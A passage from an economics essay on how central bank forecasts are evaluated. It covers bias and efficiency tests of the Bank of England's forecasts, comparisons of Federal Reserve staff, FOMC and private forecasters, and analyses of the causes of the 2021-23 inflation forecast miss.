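Coroneo ran this test on the Bank's inflation forecasts for 2014–23 and raised the threshold to 2.57 to allow for the small sample. The Bank's forecasts had smaller losses than a random walk and an autoregression in nearly every comparison. For 2014–18, however, their lead was significant under all her ways of scoring errors only for the current quarter and two years ahead. For 2019–23, the Bank beat the random walk at every horizon and the autoregression up to a year ahead when she averaged absolute errors. The result was less clear with squared errors, probably because a few very large misses, shared by all the forecasting methods, dominated the average.

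### Leaning to one side

To test for bias, staff regress the forecast errors on a constant:

ε = β + u

The estimate of β is the average error, and u is what remains of each error after subtracting that average. The regression is useful because it also gives a standard error, which shows how far the average could be from zero by chance. For the eight forecasts in the first table, the average error is only +0.1 points because the Bank's large misses in both directions cancelled out.

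Bias and accuracy are connected by an identity:

RMSE² = bias² + variance

The variance measures how widely the errors scatter around their own average. For 2022–25 the published figures divide as follows.

| Horizon | RMSE² | Bias² | Variance | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 13.7 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 26% |
| Two years | 24.0 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 63% |
| Three years | 23.0 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 63% |

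Forecast errors vary by about the same amount at every horizon, and nearly all of the extra error at two and three years is bias. One-year forecasts caught up with the surge in inflation and then overshot. In August 2022 the Bank expected inflation of 9.5% a year later, but it was 6.7%. The longer forecasts didn't swing in this way, and Coroneo observes that they stay close to the 2% target. Inflation averaged 6.3% from 2022 to 2024, so it was mostly higher than these forecasts.

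Bias is in principle much easier to reduce than scatter, because a forecaster can add a constant to every forecast. But adding 3.9 points to each two-year forecast would have helped only during the surge, and would have made the forecasts of 2015–19, which were almost free of bias, about 3.9 points too high on average. The average error was large because one rare event dominated the period, and nobody could have known the right constant beforehand.

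Bias can even be deliberate, because a committee that fears high inflation more than low inflation may prefer forecasts that are too high. Coroneo warns that standard tests will then reject forecasts that serve their users well. This defence does not apply to the Bank's inflation forecasts after 2021, which were too low.

The Bank's wage forecasts were first too high and then too low, which the average over the whole decade obscures. Two years ahead, the Bank forecast wage growth 0.8 points too high in 2015–19 and 3.1 points too low in 2022–25. To detect such changes, Abiry and colleagues calculate the bias over a moving window of 16 quarters. Among dozens of windows, a few will show large bias by chance, so they use a fluctuation test, which sets a stricter threshold to account for the repeated testing. The test finds significant bias in both directions in the one-year and two-year wage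 forecasts.

The Bank's clearest bias is in its unemployment forecasts. In 2015–19, a calm period before the pandemic and the energy shock, it forecast unemployment three years ahead a full percentage point too high on average, and bias accounted for more than 80% of the squared error.

### Using the available information

An efficient forecast can't be improved with information that the forecaster had at the time. Evaluators can't list everything a central bank knew, so they begin by testing whether the bank's own forecasts, which its staff certainly had, could have been used to improve on it. Economists call a forecast that passes this test weakly efficient.

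One test asks whether rescaling would have helped. It fits the outturn, y, to the forecast, ŷ:

y = β₀ + β₁ŷ + u

An efficient forecast has β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1, so it is best taken at face value. Suppose a bank forecasts 1% and 5% in two years, and the outturns are 2% and 4%. The fitted line is 1.5 + 0.5ŷ, where ŷ is the forecast. The forecasts varied twice as much as they should have, and anyone who noticed the pattern could have corrected them by halving their distance from 3%.

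Another check is whether a bank's forecast revisions are predictable. A bank forecasts inflation or unemployment for a given quarter many times as the date approaches, and each revision should reflect news. If the bank lowered its unemployment forecast by 0.1 percentage points in each of the last five rounds, an outsider could guess that it would do so again. The bank has probably been responding to old news a little at a time. Staff test for this by regressing the last revision for each quarter on the five before it.

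They also compare each revision with the error that remained afterwards:

ε = α + β × revision + u

If β is positive, forecasts that the bank had just raised still turned out too low, which means the bank reacted too little to the news. If β is negative, it overreacted.

Staff ran eight such tests on each variable across the horizons. A forecast fails a test if an efficient forecaster would produce a pattern at least as strong as the observed one less than 5% of the time. Inflation forecasts failed one test, wage forecasts three, GDP forecasts five, and unemployment forecasts seven. GDP forecasts were borderline on a sixth.

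The one failure for inflation came from rescaling the three-year forecasts. These hardly move from 2%, and their small movements may be unrelated to inflation three years later. The Bank of England's guide to the tests, *Forecast Evaluation Methodology*, warns that a small sample can fail to reveal a real fault, so the seven passes are weaker evidence than they seem.

The Bank's revisions to its unemployment forecasts, however, were predictable at any conventional significance level, and the Bank underused information that it could have exploited without any economic theory. The autoregression and the random walk failed the same test, though less badly, so some of the pattern may come from the way unemployment moves.

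A more demanding test checks whether the Bank's forecasts of one variable predict its errors in another. If inflation tends to exceed the forecast whenever the Bank has forecast strong wage growth, the Bank gave too little weight to its own wage forecasts when forecasting inflation. To measure this, staff regress inflation errors on wage forecasts and divide the slope by a second slope, which shows how closely actual wages followed those forecasts. A result of 0.3 would mean that each extra point of expected wage growth went with inflation 0.3 points above forecast.

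*Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, by Kanngiesser and Willems, applied this approach to forecasts made since 2011. It found that the Bank had underestimated how much real wage growth raises inflation and how much inflation responds to unemployment. Both errors would have made inflation forecasts too low when wages were rising fast and unemployment was low. The 2026 evaluation reports that the Bank also seems to have underestimated how strongly and quickly higher interest rates lower inflation, which would have made forecasts too high after rates rose. Bank staff treat these findings as indicative, because the results change with the sample and the treatment of outliers. A test with only two variables can also attribute to wages an effect that came from something else, such as a rise in energy prices that affected both wages and inflation.

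### Checking the probabilities

When a bank publishes a fan chart, an evaluator can test its stated uncertainty as well as its central forecast. For each outturn, the evaluator finds the probability the bank had given to inflation at or below that figure. If the bank's probabilities were right, these numbers will spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts. Too many near 0 and 1 mean the fan was too narrow, and too many around 0.5 mean it was too wide. If most are above 0.5, inflation was usually above the fan's median, which means the forecasts were biased downward.

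The eight errors in the first table show how much the fan's width matters. If the Bank had drawn a bell-shaped fan from its errors in 2015–19, when the one-year RMSE was 0.6, the 90% range would have extended about one percentage point either side of the forecast. That range would have been far too narrow, because four of the eight outturns fall clearly outside it and a fifth lies on its edge, when we would expect fewer than one outside.

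If we instead draw the fan from the RMSE for the whole decade, which was 2.4, the 90% range becomes about 3.9 points either side. Only one outturn falls outside it, and three land in the darkest central band, where we would expect 2.4 outturns. This fan passes easily, but only because its width was calculated from errors that include the ones we are testing it on. The same problem will arise if anyone uses the Bank's fans of July 2026 to judge how well it understood the risks of 2022, because those fans take their width from errors up to mid-2025 and can be tested fairly only on later outturns.

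A fan chart can pass a calibration test without being useful. A bank that drew the same very wide fan every quarter could be right about the probabilities on average, but its charts would not show the committee whether this year was riskier than last. Among fans that pass, the narrowest is the most informative.

Staff scored only the central forecasts in the 2026 evaluation and left out the fan charts, although the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Package* shows that the software they released can handle probability forecasts. The evaluation therefore leaves open whether the Bank's stated uncertainty accurately reflected how much it did not know. This matters a good deal for a committee that has to decide how far to guard against a bad outcome.

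### How much evidence is there?

Ten and a half years of quarterly forecasts provide only 43 forecasts for the current quarter, 39 one-year errors and 31 three-year errors. Dividing the decade into calm and turbulent periods leaves far fewer in each.

It is even unclear which forecasts the 2022–25 figures cover. Staff say in a note to the accuracy table that the figures use forecasts made from February 2022. The three-year figures would then cover only the forecasts of February, May and August 2022, because the outcomes of later ones were still unknown. But the published two-year RMSE of 4.9 does not fit that description. The two-year forecasts made in the four rounds of 2022 missed by +1.4, −0.1, 0.0 and +1.1 points. To produce an RMSE of 4.9, the three two-year forecasts of 2023 that could be scored would have had to miss by more than seven points each, at a time when inflation was far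 below its peak.

The figures do fit if staff sorted the errors by the date of the outturn. Each horizon then has about 15 errors, and the three-year ones come from forecasts made between February 2019 and August 2022. Elsewhere in the same evaluation, staff group forecasts by the date they were made and find a two-year bias of nearly 2 points for those since August 2021, about half the 3.9 in the table. Sorting by outturn brings in forecasts made before the pandemic closed the British economy, such as the January 2020 forecast of inflation in early 2022.

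Because the forecasts overlap, even 15 errors provide much less evidence than 15 independent ones would. In Coroneo's figures for 2019–23, the correlation between one three-year error and the next is 0.94, so each new error adds little information. Dividing the number of errors by the horizon in quarters gives a rough estimate of how many independent errors they represent. Fifteen errors are then equivalent to about four independent ones at one year, two at two years, and little more than one at three years.

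This changes the result of the test for bias. If the 15 errors at two years are treated as independent, their average of 3.9 points is about five standard errors from zero. If they amount to only two independent errors, the average is 1.8 standard errors from zero, and the threshold for statistical significance in so small a sample is 12.7. At one year, the distance falls from 2.3 standard errors to 1.2. Inflation certainly exceeded the forecasts by a wide margin, but we can't tell from this record whether the Bank habitually forecasts too low or failed to foresee a single rare event.

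The starting date also affects the measured error for the calm period. Coroneo's figures for outturns in 2014–18 imply a one-year RMSE of about 1.1 points, nearly double the Bank's 0.6 for 2015–19. Her period includes outturns from 2014 and 2015 that the Bank had forecast before its evaluation begins in February 2015, and forecasts in those years were too high. The one-year RMSE roughly tripled after 2018 on her figures, compared with a sixfold rise after 2019 on the Bank's.

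The Bank's Independent Evaluation Office examined forecasts up to 2014 and found those for unemployment biased and inefficient, as Abiry and colleagues recount. The 2026 evaluation found the same problems in later unemployment forecasts. Although the samples are small, the same result in two periods with different shocks suggests a lasting fault. The case against the unemployment forecasts is therefore stronger than the case against the inflation forecasts, even though the inflation errors were much larger.

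### Marking one's own work

The Bank's own staff wrote the 2026 evaluation and chose its benchmarks, its periods and the wording of its summary. They claim in the summary that none of the alternatives "would have outperformed the Bank's forecasts over the past decade", which is hard to reconcile with the autoregression's record on unemployment. However, they also published that record and the failed efficiency tests, which staff intent on flattering the Bank would have left out.

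Outsiders can check the results because the Bank released the forecasts, the outturns and the code. Anyone can load the data, change the starting date or add a rival model. Three academics advised on the methods. In July 2023 the Bank's governing board had also asked Ben Bernanke for an outside review, published as *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024). Some tests have not been run, including one on the fan charts, but critics can use the open data to run them.

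## Comparing central bank forecasters with private ones

Banks, consulting firms and large companies also pay economists to predict inflation. If the officials who set interest rates could predict it more accurately than these outsiders, that would be a good reason to leave the decision to them. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts were about as accurate as those of outside organisations, but that comparison covers only a decade. The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts go back to 1965. Private forecasters could not see them at the time, so a comparison can show whether the staff knew something that outsiders did not.

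### The staff's early lead

Christina and David Romer, of the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known comparison. In *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000), they concluded that the Fed knew a good deal about future inflation that commercial forecasters did not. Their evidence appeared earlier in a working paper, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996), which compares Fed staff forecasts from late 1965 to 1991 with three private sources: the Blue Chip survey of about 50 banks, companies and consulting firms; the forecasting firm Data Resources (DRI); and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The forecasts are for the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the economy produces.

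The Romers did not ask whose errors were smaller. They asked whether private forecasters could have improved their forecasts if they had seen the staff's. To find out, they fitted this equation:

private error = α + β × (staff forecast − private forecast) + u

Suppose private forecasters expect inflation of 5% and the staff expect 4%. Leaving α aside, if β is 0, the staff forecast adds nothing and the best guess remains 5%. If β is 0.5, the best guess is 4.5%, and if β is 1, it is the staff's own forecast of 4%. For inflation four quarters ahead, the Romers estimated β at 1.00 for the Blue Chip consensus, 1.53 for DRI and 1.73 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They concluded that someone with both forecasts should discard the private one. The staff forecast helped much less for the current quarter, where the estimates of β ranged from 0.16 to 0.62.

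The staff did especially well in the early 1980s, when they foresaw a sharp fall in inflation that private forecasters missed. But β stayed around 1 when the Romers left out the period from October 1979 to December 1984. It also held up when they put the staff at a disadvantage by using their forecast from the month before. Even someone who bought two or three private forecasts should have relied almost entirely on the staff's for anything beyond the next quarter.

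The Romers thought the staff forecast inflation better because they were better at interpreting information that everyone had, since the Fed spent far more on forecasting than even the largest commercial firm. The staff received official statistics at most a few days early, which could hardly help them predict inflation a year ahead. They might also have known the committee's plans for interest rates. But in that case, an unusually high staff forecast for inflation would often have meant that the staff expected looser policy, and the Fed would then have cut rates. The Romers instead found that the Fed had a modest tendency to raise rates after such forecasts.

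### How the lead shrank

In *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (2008), Antonello D'Agostino of Ireland's central bank and Karl Whelan of University College Dublin repeated the exercise with ten more years of data. They compared the staff forecasts with the Survey of Professional Forecasters and with a naive forecast that inflation would equal its average over the past four quarters. They also fitted actual inflation to the staff and private forecasts together to see how much weight to give each. The table gives their results for inflation four quarters ahead, with the staff and private errors calculated from the ratios they published. Mean squared error is the square of the RMSE.

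| | 1974–91 | 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, naive forecast | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Mean squared error, staff | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Mean squared error, private forecasters | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Best weight on the staff forecast | 1.57 | 0.28 |
| Best weight on the private forecast | −0.53 | 0.34 |
| Share of the variation in inflation that the two forecasts explain | 65% | 10% |

In the earlier period, when the staff's advantage was largest, their typical miss was about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the private forecasters. After 1991 everyone's errors shrank because inflation moved much less. The weight on the staff forecast also fell, and was no longer statistically different from zero. The staff's forecasts of economic growth four quarters ahead were significantly worse than always predicting the past average.

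D'Agostino and Whelan describe this as the Fed losing its advantage at a one-year horizon. Yet by their own figures, the staff's mean squared error was 39% below the private forecasters' in the earlier period and still 36% below it in the later one. Both results can hold because the regression includes a constant, which corrects any steady tendency to forecast too high or too low. Private forecasters who were always half a point too high would have large errors, but might follow the ups and downs of inflation as well as the staff did. A weight is also hard to estimate from 40 quarters in which inflation barely moved, so the loss of significance does not prove that the staff forecast had become useless.

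Other economists found the same split. Hubert (2014) surveys this literature in *Revisiting the Greenbook's Relative Forecasting Performance*. He reports that Gamber and Smith (2009) found that the staff's inflation errors were significantly smaller than private forecasters' over 1968–2001. For the more recent years, he says, they found that the staff still led in a direct comparison of errors but no longer in the regressions. Hubert's own tests, on data to 2001, suggest that the lead narrowed but did not disappear. He also cites Reifschneider and Tulip (2007), who found the staff and the private survey equally accurate from 1986 onwards.

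The staff's lead over private forecasters may have narrowed partly because inflation became less predictable. When D'Agostino and Whelan predicted each quarter's inflation from the previous quarter's, the coefficient fell from 0.84 before 1992 to 0.32 afterwards. In a model this simple, the square of the coefficient is the share of the variation that a forecaster can predict, so that share fell from about 71% to 10%. According to Hubert, Gamber and Smith thought this explained the narrowing. Hubert doubts it, because the change made prediction harder for everyone.

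D'Agostino and Whelan prefer an explanation based on the Fed's growing openness. By the early 1990s the Fed had made clear its commitment to low inflation, and in 1994 it began to announce its interest rate decisions. Outsiders no longer had to guess how much inflation the committee would tolerate, which the staff had probably always understood better. If so, some of what the Romers credited to skill was inside knowledge. The staff did keep a lead in predicting inflation in the current quarter, where a large team helps because it can track details such as changes in state sales taxes and car dealers' rebates. Whelan once worked on that team, as the paper discloses. He and D'Agostino doubt that this lead matters much for setting interest rates.

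The Fed also has information that outsiders cannot get, because it supervises banks and gives them confidential ratings for soundness. Hubert describes work by Peek, Rosengren and Tootell, who found that these ratings would have significantly improved private forecasts of inflation and unemployment, even a year after supervisors had collected the information.

### Forty years of forecasts, and the largest misses

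The longest recent comparison is *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, published in May 2026 by Chudik and Martínez García, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They matched each of 318 Fed staff forecasts made between July 1980 and December 2019 with the Blue Chip consensus from the same month, then scored how well both predicted consumer price inflation over the next four quarters. The Blue Chip survey often came out a few days before the staff forecast, so the staff sometimes had slightly newer data.

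Even so, the staff's forecasts were slightly less accurate than the private consensus, with a mean squared error of 1.63 compared with 1.58. These figures correspond to typical misses of 1.28 and 1.26 percentage points, a difference too small to matter. A simple average of the two forecasts did slightly better than either, with a mean squared error of 1.54.

We can use the averaged forecast's score of 1.54 to work out how far apart the forecasters usually were. The mean squared error of an average of two forecasts equals the mean of their separate scores minus a quarter of the average squared gap between them. The mean of 1.63 and 1.58 is 1.605, which is 0.065 above 1.54, so the average squared gap is 0.26. The staff and the outsiders therefore typically differed by about half a point, while both missed by well over a point. Averaging helped so little because they were making the same mistake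 most of the time.

Chudik and Martínez García also looked at the largest misses in each direction.

| Forecast errors, 1980–2019 (percentage points) | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | −2.63 | −1.84 | +1.61 | +2.17 |
| Blue Chip | −2.61 | −2.04 | +1.20 | +1.60 |
| Average of the two | −2.51 | −1.93 | +1.32 | +1.87 |

Inflation exceeded the staff forecast by at least 2.17 points one time in twenty, compared with 1.60 points for the private consensus. When inflation was unexpectedly low, the staff did somewhat better at the 10th percentile, but their lead was smaller than the private forecasters' lead on the high side, and it disappeared at the 5th percentile.

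The largest forecast errors matter in judging a central bank because small ones do little harm. A committee that expects 2% inflation and gets 2.3% will hardly regret its decision. If it gets 4.2%, it has probably kept interest rates too low for a year, and any correction will take another year or more to work. If harm grows with the square of the error, an error of 2.17 percentage points does 1.8 times as much damage as one of 1.60. Unexpectedly high inflation is also the danger governments had most in mind when they made central banks independent. If two forecasters have the same average score but one makes larger errors when inflation rises sharply, that one is less suited to guarding against it.

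I would not make too much of the gap, however: private forecasters owed part of it to a habit of forecasting high.

The 10th and 90th percentiles of the staff's errors are almost equally far from zero, while the midpoint between the private forecasters' percentiles is about 0.4 points below zero. Adding 0.3 points to every staff forecast would have lowered the 95th percentile of the staff's errors from 2.17 to 1.87, closing about half the gap with the private forecasters, but it would have made the staff's forecasts worse whenever inflation came in low. The evidence is also limited, because only 16 of the 318 forecasts are in the top twentieth. The staff made about eight forecasts a year, each looking a year ahead, so those 16 could come from two or three episodes.

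Chudik and Martínez García averaged the errors over successive groups of 100 forecasts across the four decades. The staff were more accurate in the early groups, but the private consensus was generally more accurate from the early 2000s. At that time, during a scare about falling prices, some staff forecasts differed sharply from the private ones, and inflation did not turn out as those staff forecasts predicted. Staff forecasts generally departed more from recent experience than the consensus did, but this did not make them more accurate.

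### Does the committee improve on its staff?

Members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) see the staff forecast before they settle their own, so they have a chance to correct its mistakes. Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, tested whether they did, using the forecasts that the committee sent to Congress twice a year between 1979 and 2001. Their regressions used both forecasts to predict the actual outcomes. For inflation, the best-fitting weights were 1.10 on the staff forecast and −0.10 on the committee's, and the result for unemployment was similar. The committee showed some sign of improving on the staff forecast only for growth, mostly after 1990.

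The mean squared error for inflation was 0.89 for the committee and 0.71 for the staff. The difference is statistically significant, though the committee's typical error was only a tenth of a point larger. Both groups overpredicted inflation, the committee by 0.38 points on average and the staff by 0.25, and the committee's larger bias explains a little under half of the difference in mean squared error. This is a poor result for the committee, because members could have matched the staff by copying their forecasts, and they had up to two more weeks of data.

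The committee also seems to have acted on its own view. When its inflation forecast was one percentage point above the staff's, it tended to set interest rates about 0.3 percentage points higher than its usual response to the staff forecast would imply, though the evidence for this link is only marginally significant. The Romers nevertheless suggested that the staff should present several policies with their likely results, and that the committee should choose among them without debating the forecasts.

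Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, reply that the Romers' comparison is unfair. The staff forecast the most likely outcome under their model. The committee suspects that the model is wrong in some unknown way and wants a policy that will work tolerably well anyway. To find one, it imagines an opponent who distorts the staff's model to do the most damage, then picks the interest rate that holds up best. On this view, the committee's published forecast describes that worst case, which nobody should expect to happen.

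A stripped-down example shows the idea. Suppose the staff expect inflation to be m points above target, and the imaginary opponent can push it a further v points. The opponent wants to make the damage, ½(m + v)², as large as possible but pays a penalty of ½θv² for straying from the staff's model. The opponent's best choice is

v = m / (θ − 1)

where θ is greater than 1 and measures the committee's trust in the model. If the staff expect inflation one point above target and θ is 5, the committee plans for 1.25 points. With θ at 11, it plans for 1.1. A committee that trusted the model completely would repeat the staff forecast.

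Ellison and Sargent's full model also includes unemployment, whose normal level the committee cannot observe. They show that the worst case can combine higher inflation with lower unemployment, because that combination signals persistent trouble later. In the Romers' data, the committee's forecasts differed from the staff's in this way. A careful committee could therefore have produced the record that the Romers criticised, and the Romers' test cannot rule this out.

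It is harder to believe that the committee was actually doing this. Members today are asked for the path they think most likely, not a worst case. Later data also fit the theory less well. *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast*, from Brookings, compares 142 pairs of forecasts made from 2007 to 2017. The committee's median for headline inflation was above the staff's in 75% of cases and below it in 1%. But in the simple example, a committee that feared the worst would forecast less inflation than its staff when inflation was under 2%, as it mostly was in the 2010s. The committee was also above the staff on unemployment more often than below, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The full model might fit these results under different assumptions, but a theory that can be used to excuse errors in either direction is little help in judging a committee.

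The Brookings comparison is otherwise reassuring about the committee. Its forecasts of inflation for the following year differed from the staff's by an average of only 0.24 points, and the two had almost identical errors. In December 2015 the committee expected inflation of 1.6% over 2016 and the staff expected 1.2%. Inflation was 1.7%, so the committee was closer. Over the decade, however, the same things surprised both groups at the same time, and the members' forecasts were no better or worse than the staff's.

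### Who did better in 2021–2023?

The staff forecasts for 2022 and 2023 are still secret, so we have to rely on the committee's forecasts for inflation after the pandemic. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025), by François Gourio and Kavitya Sarma, compares the committee's median projection for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, with forecasts from two surveys of professionals. One survey covers primary dealers, the financial firms that trade directly with the Fed, and the other is the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The table gives the average size of each group's errors in percentage points, ignoring the sign.

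| Forecasts made | Horizon | Committee | Primary dealers | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–19 | One year ahead | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 2011–19 | Two years ahead | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 2020–23 | One year ahead | 1.39 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| 2020–23 | Two years ahead | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The committee was slightly more accurate in every row, but its members submitted their forecasts last, a couple of weeks after the dealers and about a month after the professional forecasters. Each month's price figures were changing the outlook, so this later timing could account for the whole difference. In December 2021 the committee expected core inflation of 2.7% in 2022, while the dealers had forecast 2.5% and the professional forecasters 2.3%. Core inflation was 4.7%, so all three groups missed by at least two points, and the differences between them hardly matter by comparison.

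Ordinary households forecast inflation during the pandemic more accurately than professionals did. The New York Fed and the University of Michigan ask consumers every month how much they expect prices to rise over the next year. Before the pandemic, their answers had been clearly less accurate than professional forecasts. When it began in early 2020, households raised their expectations while professionals lowered theirs, and households then expected the high inflation to last. They remained more accurate until the first half of 2023, when professionals again became the better forecasters. The Chicago Fed study finds that this pattern holds even after allowing for households always expecting more inflation than professionals do.

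This counts against the idea that training and full-time attention guarantee better foresight, but it does not mean that a central bank should replace its forecasts with a consumer survey. Households pay most attention to conspicuous prices such as food and petrol, which usually misleads them, and we cannot tell from one episode whether they understood something or their usual mistake happened to point the right way. The committee and the professionals use similar economic theories and follow the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

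### What equal accuracy means for delegation

If central bankers forecast inflation no better than a private consensus, forecasting skill is a weak reason to let them set interest rates. A finance minister could subscribe to the Blue Chip survey and know about as much as they do about where inflation is heading.

The Fed's forecasting can be useful even if private forecasts are equally accurate, because private forecasters learn from the Fed. In their 1996 paper, the Romers found that when the Fed raised its target interest rate by one percentage point, private forecasters raised their inflation forecasts by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, apparently because they took the move as a sign of what the Fed knew. The Fed's policy committee now publishes its projections and explains its decisions, so outsiders can learn far more. The private consensus might well become less accurate if the Fed stopped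 forecasting. The consensus is also hard to beat because it combines dozens of forecasts whose errors partly cancel out.

The argument from inflation bias holds in any case, because it concerns the temptation to inflate and assumes that politicians have forecasts as good as anyone's. The invented example in the opening section shows how little it depends on forecasting skill. A conservative banker lowered the average loss to society from 40 to 27.9. Suppose that forecast errors feed one for one into inflation. Each unit of mean squared error then adds 2 to the loss in the example, whoever is in charge. If the minister and the banker forecast equally well, the banker's advantage of 12.1 is unchanged. The banker would lose it only with a mean squared error about 6 higher than the minister's. If the minister's typical error were 1.3 points, roughly that of both the staff and the Blue Chip consensus,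 the banker's would have to reach 2.8.

Those figures depend on invented preferences, but they show why a government can sensibly delegate to people who forecast no better than others. It can reasonably demand that they forecast no worse, because the committee can read both its staff's forecast and the private consensus before it votes. A simple average of the two has been slightly more accurate than either, so a committee whose forecasts were persistently worse than that average would be wasting information it already had.

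## Finding the causes of a large miss: the inflation of 2021–2023

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that British inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and return gradually to the 2% target by the end of 2023. Inflation was 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter, and it did not come back near the forecast path until mid-2024. The Fed, the ECB and private forecasters missed the same surge. A miss like this may be a reason to change an institution if its officials have a lasting misunderstanding of how inflation works, but not if they were just unlucky.

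### Rerunning an old forecast

Economists look for the causes of a miss by putting the true figures into the old forecast. In a footnote to his speech of June 2026, Taylor writes a forecast as F = f(D; M), where D stands for the data and conditioning assumptions and M for the model. Call the assumptions made at the time D₀, the figures that later came true D₁, the model in use M₀ and the outturn y. The forecast error then splits into two parts:

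y − f(D₀; M₀) = [f(D₁; M₀) − f(D₀; M₀)] + [y − f(D₁; M₀)]

The first bracket shows how far the forecast moves when staff replace the wrong assumptions with the true figures. The second is the error that would have remained even with the true figures.

Suppose a bank forecasts inflation of 3% on the assumption that gas prices stay flat. Gas prices then triple, and inflation reaches 8%. When staff put the true gas price into the old model, it gives 5%. Two points of the five-point error come from the gas assumption and three from something else. That could be an event no assumption covered, such as a failed harvest, or a fault in the model or in the judgement staff added to it. One rerun can't separate these causes, but rerunning a series of forecasts can help distinguish them, because unrelated shocks should push inflation sometimes above the forecast and sometimes below it, while a fault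 in the model tends to produce the same error repeatedly.

The answer also depends on which model staff use. Suppose that after the gas shock they rebuild the model so that gas prices feed more strongly into other prices. Using the true gas price then adds four points to the forecast instead of two, and the share of the error that staff can attribute to the gas assumption rises from 40% to 80%. The extra two points arose because the old model underestimated how much gas prices affect other prices, but staff using the new model would count them as bad luck.

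### The Bank of England's 8.2 points

Bank of England staff attribute about half of the peak error to energy. The August 2021 forecast took its gas prices from the futures market, and a year later the actual price was more than four times what the Bank had assumed. Much of the rest came from the export prices of Britain's trading partners, which jumped when supply chains could not keep up with demand after the pandemic.

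| Source of the error in late 2022 | Percentage points | How staff estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | About 4 | Updated the old forecast with a model adopted in 2025 |
| Foreign export prices, usual effect | Nearly 1 | Ran the actual export prices through the models of August 2021 |
| Foreign export prices, extra effect | About 2 | Studied the detailed price figures afterwards |
| Everything else | About 1 | The remainder |

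Staff conclude that energy and other global factors can "broadly account for" the peak error. This explains where the price pressure came from, but the forecasters may still be responsible for part of the error.

The energy estimate comes from a version of COMPASS in which the Bank improved the treatment of energy after the shock. Staff gave this model the actual direct contribution of energy to consumer price inflation, as well as the wholesale price of gas. The model therefore had to predict only how household energy bills would affect other prices and spending, not how gas prices would affect those bills. If the Bank had also misjudged the effect of gas prices on bills, this method would count that mistake as part of the energy surprise.

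Bank staff forecast foreign export prices themselves rather than taking them from the markets, and they repeatedly revised those forecasts upwards in 2021 and 2022. The extra two points arose because the higher prices reached British shops faster and more fully than the Bank's models assumed. This was an understandable fault in the models, since firms had rarely all faced shortages at once. By this count, about four points came from a price path the Bank took from the markets, three came from its own view of export prices and their effects, and one remains unexplained.

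These figures are rough. Staff obtained them by different methods, and they may overlap, because expensive energy also raised foreign exporters' costs. They also leave out the effect of interest rates. The Bank had raised rates by 5.15 points by September 2023, whereas markets in August 2021 had implied 0.45. Higher rates reduced inflation, so the forces pushing it up added somewhat more than 8.2 points.

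A wrong assumption can also be a mistake of judgement. In August 2022, with gas at record prices, the Bank's central forecast assumed that energy would stay expensive. The Bank used the lower path implied by futures prices only in an alternative scenario. It switched to the futures path in November, and energy prices then fell even faster than that path implied. The August assumption probably helps explain why the Bank's inflation forecast for the following summer was nearly three percentage points too high.

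### Why inflation stayed high

The reruns explain much less of what happened after the peak. Staff ran the true paths of energy prices, interest rates, the exchange rate and public finances through the models of the time, but these explained little of the two-year-ahead errors in the forecasts the Bank made between November 2021 and August 2022. Inflation was on average higher than those forecasts, even though energy prices turned out lower than the Bank had assumed. Using the correct energy prices would have lowered the forecasts and made their average error larger.

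Wage growth two years ahead also exceeded forecasts made since August 2021, by nearly 3 percentage points on average. Staff think a large part of the reason was second-round effects, as workers sought higher pay to make up for higher prices.

To measure this, they adapted a model that Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard built for the United States. They start the model at the end of 2019, feed in the actual shocks since then, such as those to energy and food prices, and compute wages, prices and expectations quarter by quarter. They then run it again with the link from prices to wages switched off. The difference in inflation between the two runs is the second-round effect, which added nearly a percentage point in late 2023 and then began to fade.

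The Bank's committee had partly anticipated this and added an allowance for persistent inflation to its forecasts. The allowance made the errors smaller on average, but it was not large enough. Export prices also fell less than staff had forecast, which added half a point to the average two-year error. Staff also suggest that workers may have become less willing to accept cuts in real pay, or that firms may now raise prices more for a given rise in wages. Kanngiesser and Willems's finding that the Bank had underestimated the effect of wages on inflation is consistent with these explanations, but it comes from many of the same forecasts, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

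This unexplained part matters more for judging the Bank than the large error at the peak. A central bank cannot increase the supply of gas, and its interest rate has little effect on inflation in the next few months, but it can affect domestic spending and pay over the following two years. The reruns therefore explain the part of the surge that the committee could do least about better than the part it is responsible for controlling.

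### The European Central Bank

The ECB's staff first examined their errors in the spring of 2022, in *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2022). They estimated that wrong conditioning assumptions, mainly about energy, explained around three quarters of the errors in 2021 and early 2022. They also mentioned supply bottlenecks that lasted longer than expected, a faster recovery, and possibly a stronger effect of energy prices on other prices.

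The share that assumptions could explain then fell during 2022. In a later ECB analysis (2024) of forecasts made only one quarter ahead, wrong assumptions about oil prices typically explained about 90% of the error in forecasting energy inflation before the pandemic, but about 40% from 2020 to 2023. Gas had become more important, so staff added it to their models as a separate influence. Yet even with the true prices of both oil and gas, the models would have forecast energy inflation much too low in 2022 and much too high in early 2023. Euro countries set household tariffs in different ways, and governments had intervened heavily to hold bills down. The Bank of England's energy calculation cannot reveal this kind of error, because it starts from energy's actual contribution to inflation.

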